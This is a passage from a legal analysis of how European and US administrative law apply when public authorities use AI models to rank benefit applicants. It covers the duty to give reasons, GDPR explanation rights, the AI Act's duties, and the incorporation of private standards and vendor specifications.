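Another judgment that December, number 8472, held that an algorithm may not be the only basis for a decision and that a person must be able to check the automated result and confirm or reject it. Parliament has since enacted a similar rule. Law 132 of 2025 lets public administrations use AI to support their decisions, but a person must keep the power to decide and sole responsibility for the outcome.

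Of the three countries' rules, the Italian requirement about design bears most directly on vendors' values. The ministry commissioned software for one purpose and could have specified every priority. A housing authority that buys a general model gets one the vendor has already tuned, and the vendor's staff didn't balance severity against waiting time for anyone. The authority's closest equivalent to the design stage is its own setup, when it chooses weights, writes the system prompt and checks the results on test files. If it does none of this and asks for a ranking by "greatest need", a caseworker's later approval may satisfy the rule that a human decides, but nobody in the administration has balanced the interests in advance.

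The same reasoning would require the authority to repeat this work after an update. The 2019 judgment makes testing and updating the administration's own tasks, so a vendor's assurance that the new version performs better would not be enough. The authority could run old files through the new version and look for pairs whose order had changed, but unless it had adopted its own weights, it would have no standard for deciding which order was right.

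## What reasons must authorities in the EU give?

An authority that has chosen its own weights must still justify the result to an unsuccessful applicant. Where EU law applies, even an applicant for a discretionary grant can rely on the duty to give reasons. In the United States, by contrast, the constitutional right to reasons mainly protects people already entitled to a benefit.

### Who owes reasons, and how full must they be?

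Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) requires the EU's legal acts to state the reasons on which they are based. Article 41 of the Charter includes an obligation to give reasons in the right to good administration. Both bind the EU's own institutions, bodies and agencies. In *YS* (2014), a case about residence applicants who wanted to see the legal analysis in their files, the Court of Justice confirmed that Article 41 is not addressed to the member states.

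The duty to give reasons binds national authorities whenever they apply EU law, because it is a general principle of that law. An early example is *Heylens* (1987). Georges Heylens was a Belgian football trainer at the club in Lille, and the French government refused to recognise his Belgian diploma. Its only explanation was a reference to a committee's unfavourable opinion, which gave no reasons. The Court held that Heylens had to be able to find out why he had been refused, because otherwise he could not decide whether to sue and no court could review the refusal. A letter that refers applicant A to a model's unexplained ranking has much the same defect.

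In a purely national housing scheme, the duty to give reasons comes from national law, which may be as demanding as EU law. Under Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, the reasons for a discretionary decision should show the considerations on which the authority acted.

An authority's reasons must show its thinking clearly enough for the person affected to understand the decision and for a court to review it. How much detail that takes depends on the context, and EU courts don't expect an answer to every argument. The authority must normally give its reasons with the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court held that an institution cannot make up for a complete lack of reasons by explaining the decision once the case is in court. *Chenery* set a similar rule in the United States.

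Authorities must give fuller reasons when they have discretion. If an authority refuses a bus pass to someone aged 63, the person's age and the rule explain the refusal. In the housing case, A's severity score of 9 and B's ten points for waiting are compatible with either result, so a letter that gives only the facts of both files omits the weight given to each factor, which decided the case. The Court also linked discretion to adequate reasons in the Munich microscope case.

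Authorities must also give fuller reasons when they change their practice. In *Papiers Peints* (1975), about a cartel of Belgian wallpaper makers, the Court accepted brief reasons for a decision that follows settled practice but required an explicit account when a decision goes appreciably further than earlier ones. If a model update reverses the order of applicants like A and B, the authority would probably have to give such an account.

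### "Meaningful information about the logic involved"

Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision is also entitled, on request, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The right covers decisions within Article 22, which since *SCHUFA* include scores that officials follow closely.

The leading case on what the phrase means is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When CK asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed her to be a very good credit risk. An Austrian court ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give a proper explanation,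 but it provided nothing more. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the order, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already told her enough.

A Vienna court then appointed an expert to work out what information CK needed. The expert included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

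The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must show them which of their data the system used. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people could not understand either. Complexity does not excuse the organisation from explaining. The Court suggested that, for a profile like CK's, telling her how much different data would have changed the result might be enough.

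That suggestion works well for the housing grant if ordinary software applied weights of 0.7 to severity and 0.3 to waiting. A lost by 6.9 to 7.2, a gap of 0.3. One more point for waiting would have closed the gap, as would about 0.43 more points for severity (0.3 divided by 0.7). From these two figures, A could also work out that the authority valued a point of severity about 2.3 times as highly as a point of waiting, so an explanation meant to describe A's own data would also reveal the authority's value choice. With only one of the figures, A would learn one way to close the gap but not how the authority had ranked the two considerations.

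Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that secrecy can limit what a person receives but cannot justify refusing all information. An organisation that relies on a trade secret must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally excluded access when it would endanger a business secret, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. Review by an authority or court also protects other people's data. If A could understand the ranking only by seeing details of B's illness or debts, a judge could examine B's file and decide what A needed to know.

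### When the authority never had the vendor's information

The procedure for trade secrets depends on the organisation having the information to hand over. Dun & Bradstreet knew its own formula, but a housing authority that subscribes to a vendor's model doesn't know how the vendor tuned it. Under the GDPR, the authority still owes A the explanation because it is responsible for the processing.

The authority can comply without the vendor's help if it set the weights itself and the model only extracted dates and facts from the files. It can then explain the weighting fully, and A can check the extracted facts against the file.

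If caseworkers follow the model's own ranking, the authority will find it much harder to comply. It could rerun both files with a longer wait for A and report whether that usually puts A first. That might satisfy the Court's suggestion, although no court has confirmed this for a language model. But the authority would need the version of the model that ranked A, and the vendor may have retired it by the time A asks for reasons. If the rankings also vary when the files are unchanged, the authority may have no stable principle to report.

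A reason that the model writes afterwards is not enough, because the Court requires an explanation of the principles actually applied. CK had already been told that the method used "equal weighting", which was hard to reconcile with the result, and the Court held that Dun & Bradstreet had to explain any such discrepancy.

Article 58 of the GDPR allows a data protection authority to demand information from the "processor", usually the vendor, as well as from the body that makes the decision. It could therefore obtain tuning records that the housing authority's contract doesn't cover. But the vendor probably has no document that sets a weight for waiting time, because its staff never chose one. If so, secrecy is only part of the difficulty, because nobody at either organisation knows how much weight the model gives to waiting time. The Court does not accept complexity as an excuse, so the safest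 course for an authority in that position is not to let the model's ranking decide.

A's right to information about the system's logic is weaker if a caseworker really makes the decision, because Article 22 then doesn't apply. The general duty to give reasons still applies, and national courts have applied similar principles to software that only partly automates a decision.

### Dutch farms and a "black box"

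The Dutch case arose because nitrogen from livestock farms, traffic and industry was damaging protected nature across the Netherlands. Of the country's 162 areas in the EU's Natura 2000 network, 118 had too much nitrogen. In 2015 the government adopted a programme meant to reduce nitrogen while leaving room for new farms, roads and houses. Applicants for permits had to use AERIUS, government software that calculated how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each area.

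The province of Noord-Brabant granted permits to six farms near two peat bogs. An environmental group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged them and argued, among other things, that outsiders could hardly examine the assumptions and calculations behind the programme and AERIUS. The country's highest general administrative court ruled on the case on 17 May 2017.

The Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017) required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions in the software used for partly automated decisions. They had to do so fully, in good time and without waiting for a request, so that opponents could have this information assessed and, if necessary, dispute it with reasons. The judges accepted that partly automated decisions can be efficient, but reasoned that someone who can't see what the software relies on faces a "black box" and is at an unfair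 disadvantage in court.

The court then applied this standard to two of the programme's assumptions and ruled for the group on both. The programme relied on a forecast that nitrogen deposits would keep falling, although the amount of ammonia in the air had not fallen since 2000. The province replied that the forecast allowed for this, but nothing in the published documents showed how. The ministers had also assumed economic growth of 2.5% a year as a cautious figure that left a safety margin. They did not state what growth they actually expected, so nobody could tell how large the margin was.

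The word "choices" matters here as much as "data". New rules on barns, manure and animal feed were supposed to cut ammonia by 6.4 kilotonnes a year, and the programme made half of that reduction available for new economic activity. Allowing half for farming and building was a value choice that no measurement could show to be right. People could argue about it because the ministers had made it openly.

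The ministers who had designed the programme had the duty to publish, but the permits at risk were the province's. A housing authority that relies on a private vendor would be in a similar but harder position, because the vendor has no comparable duty to publish. The comparison is limited because EU nature law demands near certainty that a project will do no harm, which gave the judges particular reason to want every assumption explained. But in 2018 the Dutch Supreme Court used the same reasoning in a dispute about automated property valuations for tax, which suggests that the reasoning applies well beyond nature permits.

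In its 2017 ruling, the court left the six permits in place, gave the ministers a chance to repair the gaps, and referred questions about nature law to the Court of Justice. In May 2019, after receiving the answers, the court held that the programme could not support permits at all, mainly because it relied on future benefits for nature that were not yet certain.

### Italy: a rule that people can read

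Italy's Council of State reached a similar position in the case of the teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to posts far from home. Fasano explains in *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione* that the court, in judgment 2270 of 2019, treated the algorithm as a general administrative rule made by people and applied by a computer. The algorithm therefore had to meet the same requirements as other administrative rules, starting with being open to inspection.

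The judges held that this openness requires people to be able to learn who wrote the algorithm, how it was developed, how it reaches decisions, which priorities it follows and which data it treats as relevant. As well as publishing the formula, the administration must explain the legal rule behind it, because few people can read the formula itself. A court must also be able to judge whether that rule is logical and reasonable. The teachers' algorithm did not meet these requirements, so the judges found a breach of the principles of impartiality, publicity and transparency.

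Fasano takes the requirement to mean that the explanation should accompany the algorithm from the planning stage, rather than appear only when somebody asks for access. An authority would then have to write down its rule before using the software. That is straightforward if the rule is "70% severity, 30% waiting". If the authority has only told a model to prioritise "greatest need", having to disclose its priorities would reveal, before anyone was refused, that it had no precise rule.

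In Judgment 8472 of December 2019, the Council of State held that companies that supply software for the exercise of public power accept the transparency this requires, so an administration cannot rely on their confidentiality to keep the software's workings hidden. *Dun & Bradstreet* is less firm, because it leaves a regulator or court to weigh confidentiality against transparency in each case. Neither ruling gives the authority information that the vendor has never supplied.

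It is uncertain how far the Italian rule covers advice. *I sistemi di IA nella giurisprudenza* (Benelli, 2025) quotes a 2025 judgment in which the Council of State distinguished algorithmic decisions from algorithms that only support decisions that remain "strictly" with people. The judges saw the second kind in the traditional way, as computers aiding ordinary administrative work. An authority would naturally classify a language model as the second kind, but if its caseworkers approve nearly every recommendation, an applicant can argue that the decision does not remain strictly with people.

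### Spain: the source code of an electricity discount

Spain's highest court went further and ordered a ministry to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks whether households qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills. According to *Comentario de la Sentencia del Tribunal Supremo 1119/2025*, BOSCO determines whether an applicant qualifies as a "vulnerable" or "severely vulnerable" consumer. Configuration errors in the program affected thousands of people at risk of exclusion.

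In 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical documentation. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) says the government used intellectual property as an excuse for withholding the code. The case took seven years to resolve.

The Tribunal Supremo weighed the competing interests and ruled for Civio in *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* of 11 September 2025. It treated access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against the administration, not just a principle of good government. According to Observacom's *Spanish Supreme Court recognizes the right to access the source code*, the state cannot use intellectual property rights to prevent public scrutiny. The ruling gives access to the code but doesn't reverse any refusal issued to a household. Whether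 the ministry has since released the full code is unconfirmed.

An applicant would find it harder to use this ruling against a commercial model. The ministry owned BOSCO, so disclosing its code would not reveal an outside company's secrets. The law also specified who qualified for the discount, so Civio could use the code to check for mistakes in applying the law rather than for hidden value choices.

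An applicant would also learn much less from the source code of a language model, because the model contains no readable weight for waiting time. The authority's own system prompt, scoring policy and test results would be far more useful. The authority normally holds all three, and a Spanish applicant could argue that the reasoning in BOSCO covers them.

### What the AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will require vendors to give more information to authorities, and authorities to give more to the people affected. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems. The Act defines the provider as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market. The deployer is whoever uses it.

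| Article | Who must act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions that let the deployer interpret the output, including the system's accuracy, known limits and oversight measures |
| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, resist automation bias, and override or stop it |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained staff with authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people that it helps to decide about them |
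| 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Assess the risks to fundamental rights before first use, and plan oversight and complaints |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain on request the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. They include systems that authorities use to judge eligibility for essential public benefits or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them, and the Act's preamble mentions housing assistance. The list also includes public uses in school and university admissions, recruitment, policing, asylum and border control, courts, and the dispatch of emergency services. It does not include farm permits, planning consent or public procurement, so a model could shape important value choices in those areas without these duties applying.

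The Act exempts some listed systems that perform only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting incoming documents. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. Ranking A and B by their circumstances is profiling, so the housing system would be high-risk even if a caseworker made the final decision.

Article 86 could help A most. Unlike the GDPR's right to the logic of a decision, it doesn't require the decision to be solely automated. It applies if the authority based its decision on the system's output, the decision significantly affects A, and A considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A could then demand a clear explanation of the model's role in the decision. It is debatable whether the "main elements of the decision" include the weight on waiting time, but it is hard to see how an explanation of a close ranking could leave it out.

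The duties on vendors reveal less about values. Article 13 requires information about performance and limits, but a vendor could provide all of it without saying which answers its raters preferred. It might report that a model agrees with expert rankings 94% of the time without stating whose priorities the experts followed. Private standards bodies are writing much of the technical detail. Article 27 requires an assessment of harm to particular groups, which might lead an authority to notice that its model disadvantages people with short waits, but it doesn't require the authority to justify its weights.

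An authority that uses a general-purpose chatbot, sold for office work, to rank housing applicants may become the system's *provider* under Article 25, because it has given the system a high-risk purpose that the vendor did not intend. It would then have to write the instructions required by Article 13 itself. The original vendor must cooperate and share the necessary information, unless it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A vendor that excludes such uses in its terms could therefore leave the authority without the information it needs to meet its duties as provider, though better contracts might prevent this.

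None of the high-risk duties in Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act shortly before then. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including housing benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and lifts (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The proposal on Article 22 of the GDPR, from the same Digital Omnibus package, is still pending.

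Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and it is not confirmed whether the amendment expressly postponed it. An applicant could argue that it already applies. The authority would answer that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect. Public bodies may also have longer for older systems, since the Act as adopted in 2024 gives public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems already in use into compliance, unless the systems' design changes significantly before then.

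Some parts of the Act already apply. Since February 2025 it has banned certain practices, including some forms of social scoring. Since August 2025, vendors of new general-purpose models have had to document their models' capabilities and limits for those who build systems on them; vendors of older models have until August 2027. This documentation helps an authority that builds its own application more than one that only buys access to a chatbot. The GDPR and the general duty to give reasons also apply in full, so an authority can't defend an unexplained refusal by pointing to the postponement.

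### Two letters to applicant A

Suppose the Lisbon authority has refused A's application and funded B. An unlawful letter might read:

> After careful assessment of all relevant circumstances, including the severity of your situation and the time you have waited, we have decided not to award you a grant. Our AI-assisted assessment found another applicant to be in greater need. The assessment method is the confidential property of our supplier.

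This names the right factors but doesn't show how they affected the decision, which facts the authority accepted or whether anyone considered the case. A therefore can't tell whether to dispute the severity score, the waiting time or the weighting. In the last sentence, the authority claims the kind of blanket secrecy that the Court of Justice rejected in *Dun & Bradstreet*, and referring to an "assessment" without giving reasons repeats the fault in *Heylens*.

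A lawful letter could be almost as easy to read:

> We had one grant left and two applicants. The law requires us to help those in greatest need. Under our published policy, severity counts for 70% and waiting time for 30%. Waiting counts because long periods without secure housing are harmful in themselves, and because people with serious but less urgent needs might otherwise never receive help. We scored your situation 9 out of 10 for severity, because you must leave your home this month and your child is ill, and 2 for waiting, because you applied ten weeks ago. Your total was 6.9. The other applicant's situation was less severe, but they had waited about a year, and their total was 7.2. If you had waited about 16 weeks, your totals would have been equal. An AI model summarised your file and suggested the two scores. A caseworker read the file, corrected one date and confirmed the scores.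 She also considered whether your child's illness justified an exception to the policy. She decided it did not, because the severity score already reflects the illness and the hospital has confirmed that treatment can continue from temporary accommodation. You may ask to see your file, correct any mistake and appeal.

A can now contest several things, including the policy itself. A real letter would also give the deadline for appeal and the court or office that hears it. National law may require more.

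The second letter is lawful only if it is true. If the caseworker never opened the file, or the authority invented the policy after the model had chosen B, a court that discovered this could set the refusal aside. The Court of Justice also explained in *Sytraval* (1998) that whether an authority gave reasons is a separate question from whether those reasons are sound. The letter might therefore still satisfy the duty to give reasons if the authority had copied the 70% from a vendor's model without thinking about it, much as it might satisfy due process in the United States. A would have to show that nobody at the authority had exercised the discretion, under rules such as the Italian requirement about design.

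## What does the law on privately written standards add?

An authority that took its 70% weight from a privately written document, instead of a vendor's model, would be following a common practice. Governments often give a private body's standard legal force by citing it in a law or regulation, which is called incorporation by reference. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by* (2023) explains that when a city adopts a private electrical code, the code becomes a legal requirement for buildings there. Private standards contain value choices too, since somebody has to decide how safe a child's booster seat must be and how much extra cost that safety justifies. The law lets governments adopt such choices on certain conditions, some of which would also suit AI models.

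### What a US agency must do first

Under the Freedom of Information Act (5 U.S.C. 552(a)), if a federal agency fails to publish a rule as required in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, it can't hold people to that rule unless they had actual notice of it. A private standard counts as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register has approved its incorporation by reference.

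A standard can be reasonably available even if people have to pay for it. A standard for infant slings has sold for about $50, and pipeline safety standards for about $150 each. Petitioners asked for a rule that agencies could incorporate only standards that anyone can read online for free. The Office of the Federal Register's *Incorporation by Reference* (2014) rejected this, on the grounds that the Office had no authority to require it and that agencies might have to stop using private standards. Instead, an agency must summarise the standard and explain how people can get it.

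The agency must also choose an edition of the standard. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), the Director's approval covers only that edition, and "future amendments or revisions of the publication are not included". According to the eCFR, the government's online version of the Code, the regulation must state the standard's title, date, edition and publisher. The Director checks the procedure, but only the agency can decide whether a newer edition would serve its purpose.

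Federal policy favours private standards if they were developed through the right kind of process. A 1995 statute directs agencies to use "voluntary consensus standards" instead of writing their own where that is practical and lawful, and the Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Circular A-119* (2016) provides guidance. *U.S. Updates Standards Guidance for Federal Agencies*, an account by ASTM, a large standards body, explains that agencies should check whether the process was open, balanced and driven by consensus, with due process for participants. They should also consider how much the public would have to pay to read the standard.

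### Why the edition matters

A static reference cites one fixed edition of a standard, while a dynamic reference cites whichever edition is current. The Illinois General Assembly's *Incorporation by Reference* uses only one sentence to make a reference static, excluding any amendment or edition made after the date specified.

Suppose an association of housing charities publishes an index of need that weights severity at 0.7 and waiting at 0.3, and the housing agency adopts it. Two years later, the association changes the weights to 0.8 and 0.2 in a new edition. Under a static reference, B still gets the grant by 7.2 to 6.9 until the agency reads and adopts the new edition. The new weights apply immediately under a dynamic reference, so A wins by 7.6 to 6.8 even though nobody at the agency has considered them.

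Dynamic reference raises a problem of delegation that static reference mostly avoids. With the static reference, the agency adopted an existing choice that it could read and defend, whereas the dynamic reference let the association make future choices that the agency had no way to assess in advance.

Congress itself has used dynamic references, and they have drawn constitutional criticism. *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law and the Constitutional Regulation of Federal Lawmaking* (Larkin, 2015) examines the Lacey Act, which can make it a federal crime to trade in wildlife taken in breach of another country's law. A foreign government can therefore change what is criminal in the United States. Stark (2018) objects to the federal drug statute, which defines adulterated and misbranded drugs partly by standards in the United States Pharmacopeia, a private publication. Breaking those standards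 can bring criminal penalties, and Stark argues that Congress gave the publisher no intelligible principle to follow. Defenders of the arrangement cite precedent and practical necessity.

Static references go out of date. One commenter told the Office of the Federal Register that two-thirds of incorporated standards dated from 1995 or earlier. *Incorporation by Reference in an Open-Government Age* (Bremer, 2013) treats updating as a separate challenge from public access. An agency that keeps an old version of a model has a similar problem, because the newer version may make fewer mistakes.

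### The actuaries' standard

A federal appeals court has nevertheless upheld something close to a dynamic reference. The states and the federal government jointly fund Medicaid, which pays for health care for people on low incomes. Many states pay private insurers a monthly premium for each patient. They can reclaim part of the cost from the federal government only if the premiums are "actuarially sound". In 2002 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule requiring an actuary to certify the premiums under the practice standards of the Actuarial Standards Board, a private body. The rule didn't specify an edition of the standards.

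In 2010 Congress imposed a new tax on health insurers and exempted government bodies. Five years later the Board issued a standard under which sound premiums must cover the taxes that insurers pay. States then had to reimburse their insurers for the tax, even though the states themselves were exempt. Six states sued, and a trial judge held that HHS had unlawfully delegated power to the Board and awarded the states more than $479 million.

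In *Texas v. Rettig* (2021), the Fifth Circuit reversed that judgment for two alternative reasons. The first was that HHS had set a reasonable condition for its own approval rather than given away any power. *U.S. Telecom* permits such a condition if the outsider's decision is reasonably connected to the agency's. The Board and the certifying actuaries are experts in actuarial soundness, and HHS could have reached the same result by copying the standards into its own regulations. The judges added that federal agencies had incorporated more than 1,200 private standards, and that the states' argument would endanger many of them.

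The second reason was that any subdelegation would have been lawful, because HHS kept the final say. It had "reviewed and accepted" the Board's standards, and its own actuaries checked the data, assumptions and methods behind each state's premiums before HHS approved the contract.

The claim about review is hard to accept because the court cited HHS's 2002 rulemaking, but the Board wrote the disputed standard in 2015. When the Fifth Circuit voted 11 to 5 not to rehear the case, Judge James Ho wrote for the dissenters that HHS did not review the Board's standards at all. If it disagreed with one, it could only amend or repeal its own rule. Ho also pointed out that HHS would never examine a premium that a private actuary refused to certify. A housing agency would create the same kind of private veto if its caseworkers saw only the applicants a model ranked near the top.

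The Supreme Court declined to hear *Texas v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* in March 2022. Justice Alito (2022), in a statement that Justices Thomas and Gorsuch joined, accepted that the case had procedural complications, including Congress's repeal of the tax in 2020, but criticised the result. He described the actuarial standards, which cost the states hundreds of millions of dollars, as "essentially a legislative determination" by a private group. He wanted the Court to take a suitable case if the Board's decisions had any future effect.

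Alito's statement has no legal force, and the same three justices were in the minority in *Consumers' Research* three years later. But the majority in that case relied on the private company's figures having no effect until the FCC approved them. HHS approved each Medicaid contract without separately adopting the Board's 2015 standard. *Rettig* is therefore easiest to defend on the Fifth Circuit's view that the new standard changed nothing because HHS had always expected premiums to cover all reasonable costs, including taxes.

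A housing agency could cite *Rettig* to defend a model that its vendor keeps updating, as long as officials approve each grant. The applicant would have two good replies. First, the Fifth Circuit stressed the Board's expertise in the subject of its standards, whereas an AI vendor knows how to build models but has no special knowledge of who most needs housing. Second, the court dismissed the states' APA claims because they had missed a six-year deadline, so it never decided whether HHS's statute allowed the agency to bind states to later private standards, or whether HHS should have invited public comment on the new standard.

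### Who may publish the law?

ASTM sells its standards and has sued organisations that post them online for free. In 2023, the D.C. Circuit ruled for one of them, a nonprofit, in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org*. According to *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the court held that non-commercial publication of standards incorporated into law is fair use, an exception to copyright.

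On 7 April 2026, the Third Circuit extended this reasoning to UpCodes, a for-profit business that had posted ten ASTM standards incorporated into building codes. LawNext's *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely Fair Use* (2026) reports that three of the four statutory factors favoured UpCodes and the fourth was equivocal. The court reasoned that ASTM publishes standards to tell industry about current best practice, whereas UpCodes publishes them to tell people what the law is.

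That argument depends on static reference, meaning that the law adopts a specific edition of a standard. ASTM has updated nine of the ten standards, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *ASTM v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), but UpCodes still shows the older editions because those have legal force.

The court only denied ASTM a preliminary injunction, so UpCodes has not yet won the case. The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol’s Transformative Use Clarifications*, written from the rights holders' side, argues that the court confused the company's stated mission with the actual purpose of its copying. Mass Law Blog raises concerns about standards bodies' income. Neither appeals court required agencies to supply free copies. Both protected people who publish a text that has become law, and that protection only helps if there is a text to publish.

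### Europe's harmonised standards

The EU uses private standards differently. Its legislation sets general requirements for products, and the European Commission asks European standards bodies to work out the details. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the resulting "harmonised standard" in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a product made to that standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Manufacturers may comply in other ways, but must then prove that their products meet the requirements.

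In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (C-613/14, 2016), a builder had bought crushed rock for a Dublin youth centre. The rock contained pyrite, and the building's floors and ceilings cracked. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice about the harmonised standard for such material. The Court held that the standard was part of EU law, even though a private body had written it, so the Court could interpret it. The standard implemented a directive, and the Commission had requested it, supervised the work and published its reference. That public control also makes such standards easier to reconcile with the *Meroni* doctrine. But the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the rock was of merchantable quality under the sales contract.

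*Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd* (C-160/20, 2022) concerned a standard that outsiders could not freely read. An EU directive limits a cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar and requires manufacturers to measure the tar using a method from ISO, the international standards body. A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking argued that the method understates what smokers inhale. Many filters have tiny holes that let in air. Smokers cover some of these holes with their fingers and lips, but the testing machine leaves them open. A cigarette that measures 8 milligrams on the machine might therefore deliver more than 10 to a person. The measuring method partly determined how strict the limit was, much as the length of the waiting scale could change who got the housing grant.

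The Court held that the legislature may refer to private standards, but that they bind the general public only if the EU has published them in the Official Journal. The EU had never published the ISO standards there. Tobacco companies were still bound because they could obtain the official text through national standards bodies. To decide the foundation's claim, the Dutch court had to assess the measuring method against the directive's other requirements, including a high level of health protection. The Court also held that the tobacco industry's participation in writing the ISO standards did not by itself invalidate the directive's reference to them.

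The third case, *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P, 2024), is about free access to standards. Two nonprofits asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice annulled it. The Court found an overriding public interest in disclosure because harmonised standards are part of EU law and people need to know their rights and duties. It did not decide whether the standards are protected by copyright.

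These rulings support a narrow argument that if an authority treats a private document as the rule for distributing housing grants, the applicants it refuses should be able to read that document without paying the company that wrote it. Applicants can't use the rulings to obtain a commercial model, because no EU law has made the model's output a standard.

### Standards for the AI Act

The same system will supply much of the detail of the EU's AI Act. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on subjects including risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. National standards bodies nominate experts, who write the drafts in a joint committee. Consumer and worker groups can take part, but the national bodies vote. A draft then goes out for public comment, and the Commission assesses the finished standard before publishing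 a reference to it.

The work missed its original deadline of April 2025. That October, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let a draft skip the usual final vote if it had enough support at the comment stage. The first major draft, on vendors' quality management, went out for comment at the end of that month. The missing standards were one reason the EU postponed the Act's high-risk duties. It is not confirmed which standards the committee has finished since, or whether the Commission has published a reference to any of them. If the standards do not arrive or are inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself.

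Turning some of the Act's requirements into technical detail involves a value choice. Article 9, for example, requires the vendor of a high-risk system to reduce risks until those that remain are "judged to be acceptable", but it sets no threshold. Suppose a benefits model wrongly rejects 8% of eligible disabled applicants and 5% of other eligible applicants. A standard could require the vendor to measure this gap and record why it is acceptable, which leaves the value choice to the vendor. If the standard instead caps the gap at two percentage points, the standards committee has decided for everyone how much unequal treatment is acceptable in a public benefits system.

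A cap gives every vendor the same rule, and while the draft is open for comment, people can object that two points is too lenient. But many of them will lack the time or money to follow a technical committee for years, whereas large vendors can pay staff to attend.

Neither kind of standard would specify how much weight a housing authority should give to waiting time relative to severity of need. The standards apply to AI systems across many public programmes, so they can require a vendor to disclose, test and document, but each programme's law determines what "greatest need" means. An authority that bought a fully compliant model would still have to decide how to weigh waiting time against severity.

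### Is a model update a new edition?

An agency that sends its files to whatever version of a model the vendor currently offers is much like one that uses a dynamic reference, because the judgments it now receives are not the ones it approved. Changes in the model may be even harder to detect. A standards body dates its new editions and prints the changes, so an agency can find out what is different, but in Facchini's tests GPT-4.1's decisions shifted while its dated version name stayed the same.

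The incorporation rules would probably exclude such a model from a regulation. Under the Office of the Federal Register's *IBR Handbook* (2018), the Director would not approve websites with dynamically generated content or software in application form. Open-source code could qualify, but only if the agency identified the version and supplied a copy. The office's *Incorporation by Reference Handbook* (2023) replaced that edition and has its own section on software and databases, but whether that section keeps the same limits is unconfirmed.

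These rules determine what can become part of a regulation. They don't restrict the tools officials use to reach individual decisions, and an agency would say its model is only a tool. That argument is weaker if the agency always gives the grant to the applicant the model ranks first, because the pattern in the model's rankings then works like an unpublished eligibility rule.

*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) gives an applicant some support for this argument. The Bureau of Indian Affairs had refused assistance to Ramon Ruiz and his wife, who lived near their tribe's reservation, because its internal manual restricted assistance to people living on reservations. The Supreme Court accepted that an agency with too little money may narrow eligibility, but held that the Bureau could not enforce a restriction it hadn't properly published. Extending this holding to an AI model would be new, and a court might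 reasonably distinguish the case because the housing agency, unlike the Bureau, has no written rule to publish.

### Is a behaviour specification a readable standard?

A vendor's behaviour specification looks more like a standard than the model does. OpenAI's Model Spec, for instance, has dated editions that anyone can read for free, unlike many standards incorporated into law. An agency could cite one edition in a regulation and keep a copy.

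This would achieve little, because the specification doesn't fix what the model does. If a building code requires a handrail 90 centimetres high and the builder fits one at 80, an inspector can measure the rail and a court can order the builder to replace it. A specification sets out how the vendor wants its model to behave, but tuning only partly achieves that. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI's models often disagreed despite sharing a specification.

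Perfect compliance with the Spec wouldn't solve the problem either, because two models could both follow it faithfully and rank A and B differently. A court could interpret the Spec, as the Court of Justice interpreted the standard on crushed rock, but A would still not learn why the model ranked B first.

The two kinds of document also come from different processes. A consensus standard goes through public comment and voting, and its drafters must address objections. Industry often has the most influence, as the tobacco case suggests, but rivals and critics can see a draft and oppose it. A vendor can invite comments on its specification and then ignore them. It also makes many of the most important choices, such as which answers its raters should prefer, without publishing a draft.

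### Which conditions transfer

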